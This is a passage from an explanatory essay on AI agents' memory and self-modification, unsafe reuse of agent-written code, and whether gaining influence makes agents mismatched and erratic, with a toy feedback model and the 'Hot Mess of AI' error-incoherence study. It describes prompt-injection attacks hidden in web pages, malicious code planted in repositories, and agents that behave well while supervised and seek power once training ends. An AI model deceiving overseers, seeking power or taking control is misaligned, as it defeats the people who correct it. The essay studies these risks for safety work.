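On average, every kind of memory in the table beat having none, but the gains were uneven. Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 29.3% of household tasks with no memory, but only 7.2% with ExpeL, an older method that stores lessons from experience.

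Memory improved the agents' results but did not make them noticeably more consistent. The standard deviation across three runs averaged about 2 percentage points with or without memory.

The most successful design is also meant to limit drift. The agent keeps its records, and for each task it either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it then discards. It chooses based on what has worked on similar tasks. In a direct test of discarding, Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the guidance doesn't completely break the loop, because bad guidance still affects the records used to write later guidance.

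Stored skills can be worth keeping if something checks them. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. The wrong skills lowered its success by about one task, much less than the correct ones raised it. Having another model screen new skills raised an agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding screened skills to the design with temporary guidance cut success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

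Memory can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit their own self-descriptions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the most vulnerable model, and none of the four became easier to attack. The file thus affected models that had no part in making it. The improvement probably depended on what the agents had been reading on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety.

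### Keeping the benefits without the drift

One possible defence against misplaced preferences is to filter memories by relevance. This removed every harmful memory from Dabas and colleagues' benchmark, but the test was easy because the benchmark keeps personal life and work strictly apart. In 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. When planning meals, for instance, it could discard a user's admiration for the philosopher Peter Singer, even though that admiration suggests the user is vegetarian. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its rate of 0.07 with neutral memories.

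Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose controlling what enters memory in the first place. Their design checks new memories for consistency before storing them, limits who can read them, and lets old ones fade. The weight of a memory that the agent last retrieved a time t ago is

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where η sets how long memories last and κ sets the shape of the decline. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, an unused memory keeps 37% of its weight after 30 days and 5% after 90. This would remove forgotten preferences, but it might not remove the refund rule, because an agent that uses a bad rule every day keeps it fresh. The design is conceptual, so its effect on real agents is unknown.

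Tallam's experiment suggests that undoing a change requires restoring both the memories and the description, much as Zhuang and colleagues' rewinding system had to restore both files and history. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, so that developers can return to a safe version.

### Reusing code that an agent wrote

An agent that writes a program and later relies on it has built part of its own environment. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first has to unpack an ordinary archive and may save a tool for doing so. It then has to unpack an archive that may contain a file with a malicious name, which could cause the file to be written outside the intended folder and overwrite part of the system.

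Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. In 34.5% of all cases the tool itself was insecure, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks that the new task required. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The list was reasonable for customer records, but the agent then reused the tool on medical records, where the list was a poor fit because age and postcode can be enough to identify a patient.

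When Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models, unsafe reuse ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. They report a rate of zero before the agents began storing tools, but that result was guaranteed, because a case counts as unsafe only if the agent reuses a stored tool. A better comparison would have the agent write a new program for the second task, since that program might be just as insecure. Without that comparison, the tests show that agents often reuse code unsafely, but not that reuse is more dangerous than writing new code.

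Agents also bring other people's code into their environment. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, even the most cautious of six models refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that model's refusal rate to 69.0%. In tests of newer models, a similar reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95.0% to 2.7%, but cut that of ByteDance's Doubao only from 88.4% to 83.0%. An attacker created the danger in these cases, but the agent would have made it permanent by adding the code to its own tools.

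All these tests stop after a single reuse or installation. They don't measure what happens when agents spend months extending code that agents wrote. An early shortcut might spread through hundreds of files, or tests and tidy structure might make later work easier. Schweim and Ahmad's experiment, in which models extended a growing codebase, is closer to ordinary software work. But a codebase gets harder to work in as it grows, whoever wrote it. To isolate the effect of agents' own code, researchers could give agents the same requests in two codebases of similar size and function, one written by agents and one by people, and compare how often the changes work.

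## Whether gaining influence makes an AI agent mismatched and less predictable

The argument that gaining influence makes an AI agent mismatched and less predictable has five premises:

1. An agent's habits work because they fit the conditions in which it learned them.
2. Influence lets the agent change those conditions.
3. The changes remove cues that the habits need.
4. Conditions change faster than the agent adapts.
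5. Habits that no longer work produce erratic behaviour.

Suppose an agent that orders stock for one grocery shop has learned to buy extra when wholesale prices rise, because rising prices have usually meant a coming shortage. It then takes over the ordering for half the shops in the country. Now its extra orders push prices up, the higher prices trigger more orders, and rising prices are no longer a good sign of a shortage. If nobody retrains the agent in time, it may alternate between overstocking and running out.

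This example satisfies every premise by design. Real agents might satisfy some and not others.

### Who argues that gaining power is a shift

Researchers treat self-induced shift as a safety problem. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists it as one of two main challenges that distribution shift creates. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes shift as especially difficult for agents because their own actions can change the environment.

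Some writers treat gaining power as a distribution shift in itself, even if the outside world stays the same. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that an AI system is safe, gives the example of moving from an environment with few options to one with more. An agent that gets the password to a bank account faces a choice it never faced before, even if the account has existed for years.

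Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains why developers find it hard to prepare for this kind of shift. They can test an agent where misbehaviour would do little damage, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take control to see whether it declines. They have to rely on good behaviour carrying over from the safe situations to the dangerous ones, and after a bad enough failure they couldn't try again. Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes the problem hopeless, since people can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them even if the friend has never had the chance.

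In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point when AI systems start to work well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that let them reshape the world. He expects their abilities to carry over, but not their alignment (their pursuit of the goals people intended).

That is nearly the opposite of the grocery agent's problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts incompetently in new conditions, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. For example, researchers trained an agent to open boxes in a simulated world where each box needed a key and keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, the agent kept skilfully collecting them, even though it couldn't use most of them. The five premises lead to incompetence,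 whereas Soares predicts that the agent will competently pursue the wrong goal.

Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. People evolved hunger and sexual desire because these led to surviving children, and later invented contraception. Their abilities had grown, but they did not use them to leave as many descendants as possible.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* replies that the human sharp left turn happened for reasons specific to evolution, so AI training need not repeat it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough outside their training conditions. It suggests that AI systems with strange motivations might be reliable enough too, but calls depending on this extremely dangerous.

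*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes the scenario closest to the five premises. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail. Their failures turn a local shock into a larger disturbance, which pushes more systems further from their training conditions, and those systems fail too. Many systems cause this shift together, so it could happen even if no single one had much influence.

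### Narrow habits and broad ones

The first premise is true almost by definition, but the conditions that a habit fits can be narrow or broad. The grocery agent's rule about prices depends on how one market behaves, while its arithmetic stays correct however much influence it gains. Soares argues that many different kinds of training teach the same general lessons about accurate thinking, which is one reason to expect abilities to carry over to new conditions. If that is right, the main risk from gaining influence is that an agent's local rules of thumb stop working, and an agent that reasons well may be able to replace them.

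Some learned behaviour also extends beyond what was trained. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned to follow instructions in English and then followed instructions in French too. Developers can't always predict which habits will carry over.

The second premise is only that an influential agent *can* change its conditions. The agent may leave most of them alone, or use its influence as termites do, to keep them close to what it needs. Much of the shift that agents face would also happen without them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists updates to outside software and attackers who change their methods among the main causes of shift.

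Influence can change an agent's conditions indirectly, though, because other parties respond to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distribution shift. It warns that an agent that learned to negotiate against too few styles of opponent could become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. For example, suppliers have much more reason to study an agent's ordering habits, and look for ways to make it overpay, when it buys for half the country than when it buys for one grocery shop.

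### When an assumption stops being true

Current agents do much worse when a change removes something that a habit relies on. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. For each task, a language model identified an assumption behind successful attempts and altered the environment to make it false. For instance, if those attempts relied on saving files in a certain folder, the altered version might make that folder read-only. The instructions and scoring stayed the same. The researchers kept only alterations that made the original solution fail but left another way to succeed.

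Seven models were run five times on each version of 345 tasks from three collections. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% in the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% in the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the third. The table shows the results for the first collection.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
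| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but about 13 percentage points worse on the altered ones.

Agents often recognised that something had changed and still failed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry an approach that had already failed.

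The researchers imposed all these changes from outside and chose them to be disruptive. The study therefore shows how much damage a false assumption does, not how often an agent's own actions make its assumptions false. Sometimes those actions make its assumptions more accurate, as on the simulated news site, where the recommender's influence left it with readers whose clicks were easier to predict.

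An agent may also cope better with a change it made itself, because it may have a record of what it did. When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, they regained on average 71.7% of the success they had lost. An agent that has locked a folder might find the command in its history. The grocery agent has no such clue, because no single order changes the price noticeably.

Training affects how well a model performs when its assumptions fail. Ordinary training on 8,000 terminal tasks raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered, its success rate on new altered tasks reached 27.6%, with almost no loss on the original ones. However, each test involved one deliberate change to a fairly contained task, and an agent with real influence might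 cause many changes at once.

### A race between change and correction

Whether an agent can keep up depends on several rates, and a small model shows how they interact. The model is our own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let g be the gap between current conditions and the conditions that the agent's habits suit. In each period, three things happen to the gap:

- Side effects of the agent's actions widen it by v.
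- Learning closes a fraction a of it by changing the agent's habits.
- Deliberate reshaping closes a fraction c of it by changing the environment.

Together these give

g(next) = g + v − (a + c)g

The gap stops changing when the corrections exactly offset the side effects, which happens at

g = v/(a + c)

The gap settles at this value only if a + c is between 0 and 2. If a + c is above 1, the corrections overshoot, and if it is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error before it, so the swings keep growing.

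Suppose that side effects and reshaping both grow in proportion to influence, u, with v = u and c = 0.1u, while learning stays at a = 0.1. The gap settles at 5 when u is 1 and at about 9.1 when u is 10. Ten times the influence less than doubles the gap because the agent also repairs its surroundings ten times as strongly.

At u = 25, by contrast, the gap starts at zero, goes to 25, −15, 49, −53 and 110, and the swings keep growing without limit. A negative gap means that conditions have gone past the point that suits the agent's habits. The same problem occurs when someone turns a shower tap too far each time, so the water goes from scalding to freezing and back.

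This agent is unstable because it uses all its influence at once. If it limited c to 1.5, its gap would settle at about 15.6, which is worse than 9.1 but steady.

Overshooting is more likely if the agent learns about each gap late. With a delay of one period, a + c must stay below 1 instead of 2. The agent with u = 10 then fails too, because its a + c is 1.1.

The outcome also depends on how quickly side effects grow compared with the ability to repair them. In the table, learning is always 0.1.

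| Side effects | Reshaping | Gap at u = 1 | Gap at u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √u | 0.1u | 5 | 2.9 |
| u | 0.1u | 5 | 9.1 |
| u² | 0.1u | 5 | 90.9 |
| u | None | 10 | 100 |

Gaining influence makes the agent better suited to its environment in the top row and much worse suited in the bottom two. The fourth premise, that conditions change faster than the agent adapts, therefore holds for some influential agents but not others. Termites are close to the top row because they have a long history of selection for good nests. The *Paenibacillus* cells that acidified their medium until they died belong at the bottom because they had no way to reshape it.

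The model assumes that the agent can measure the gap and acts to close it. People do this well when they adjust room temperature but badly when harm builds up over decades. The model also treats every widening of the gap as harmful, though a robust habit might work just as well with a gap of 9. We can't tell from the model which row a real AI agent belongs in, and no study seems to have measured one agent's side effects and repairs as its influence grew.

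### Do failing habits look erratic?

A habit can fail without becoming erratic, as the lender's rule about Oxford shoes did. The weaker terminal agents, too, often just repeated themselves.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how erratic the failures of AI models are. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

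error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 as the mistakes become purely random.

On coding tasks, where each test of the model's code is a pass or a fail, error-incoherence is the chance that a test the model has just failed would pass on a fresh attempt. Suppose a model passes a particular test in 90% of attempts. Its error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence on that test is 90%. A model that passes the same test in only 10% of attempts is worse at the task but has a lower error-incoherence, 10%.

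The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. They answered science, general-knowledge and safety questions, and some also repaired software. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent errors on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

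The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

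Critics object that the word "incoherence" suggests muddled goals or reasoning, while the measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that hardly ever made a mistake could score close to 1, and a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to every question would score 0. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would be bad at pursuing a harmful goal.

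They also point out that difficulty could explain the trend, since models reason for longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the attempts at each question into longer and shorter halves. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. This rules out differences between questions, but not the possibility that a short argument might make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one could support any of them. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

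No experiment in the study varied how much a model changed its own surroundings, so the study did not test self-induced shift. The experiment with small models came closest, because each step began where the model's previous step had ended. Error-incoherence rose as the steps went on, either because the models reached unfamiliar positions or simply because small random errors added up; the experiment can't distinguish the two. A fairer test would also start the models from equally distant positions that they had not reached themselves.

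Accumulated errors matter even without any mismatch. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several independent answers reduced variance in proportion to their number, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. The grocery agent, for example, can't average several orders after placing them.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Behaviour can also be hard to predict because it is skilful. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. He can't predict either player's next move, and would guess the same move for both in any position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. We can predict the result without predicting the moves if we know what a player wants and that the player is good at getting it.

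A traveller being driven to the airport by a friend needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well, and knows the city. Yudkowsky treats the last of these as a fact about the friend and the city together, and it is the one that mismatch threatens. The traveller should be less confident of catching the flight if the friend has spent the past month rebuilding the city's roads without keeping a map, but more confident if the friend has built a motorway straight to the airport.

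Winning a chess game doesn't change how the pieces move, so what Kasparov knows about chess still applies in the next game. An influential agent, however, can change the environment it learned to act in. Those changes could make the outcome harder to predict by making the agent's knowledge out of date, or they could make its goal easier to reach without making the outcome less predictable.

A chess player's goal is also public, while an AI agent's goal may not be. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes agents that behave well while they expect supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, then seek power more directly once they detect that training is over. Such an agent could fit its surroundings perfectly and still surprise everyone, because of what people didn't know about its goal.

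### What this means for agents that seek power

The same paper describes power-seeking as a tendency to move into positions that are useful for many different goals, for example by acquiring money, tools or allies. If influence does make agents mismatched, an agent that seeks power may be bad at keeping it, but it could still do harm before losing it. The grocery agent might lose its contract within a month, but the shelves would have been empty in the meantime. In *What failure looks like*, the cascade of failures does great damage even though the systems are working badly, and people may be unable to get rid of the powerful systems that remain afterwards.

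If an agent instead reshapes its surroundings to suit its habits, it is more likely to keep its power, and the results will depend heavily on its goal. Reducing mismatch could then make matters worse if that goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of what is worth achieving. If the second model is wrong, improving the first makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues similarly expect that if developers specify the training objective badly, that mistake will dominate as models get better and their other errors shrink.

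An agent can also do well up to a certain level of influence and then fail abruptly, as the agent in our model does. To catch this early, developers could increase an agent's influence in stages. *Safety Cases* similarly recommends gradually extending the running time of systems whose preferences may drift and watching for a rise in misbehaviour.

At each stage, developers need to record how the gap moves as well as where it settles. In our model, the gap settles at 9.1 when u is 10 and 9.4 when u is 15, and those values alone give little reason to worry about going to 25. But at u = 15, the gap swings through 15, 6, 11.4 and 8.2 before it settles, which is a warning that the agent's corrections are already overshooting.

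Staged testing has a limit, because at some stage the agent gets a real chance to take control. Carlsmith counts good behaviour at that point as meaningful evidence that the developers' methods work. But any later increase that gives the agent new dangerous options is another test that the developers must pass.
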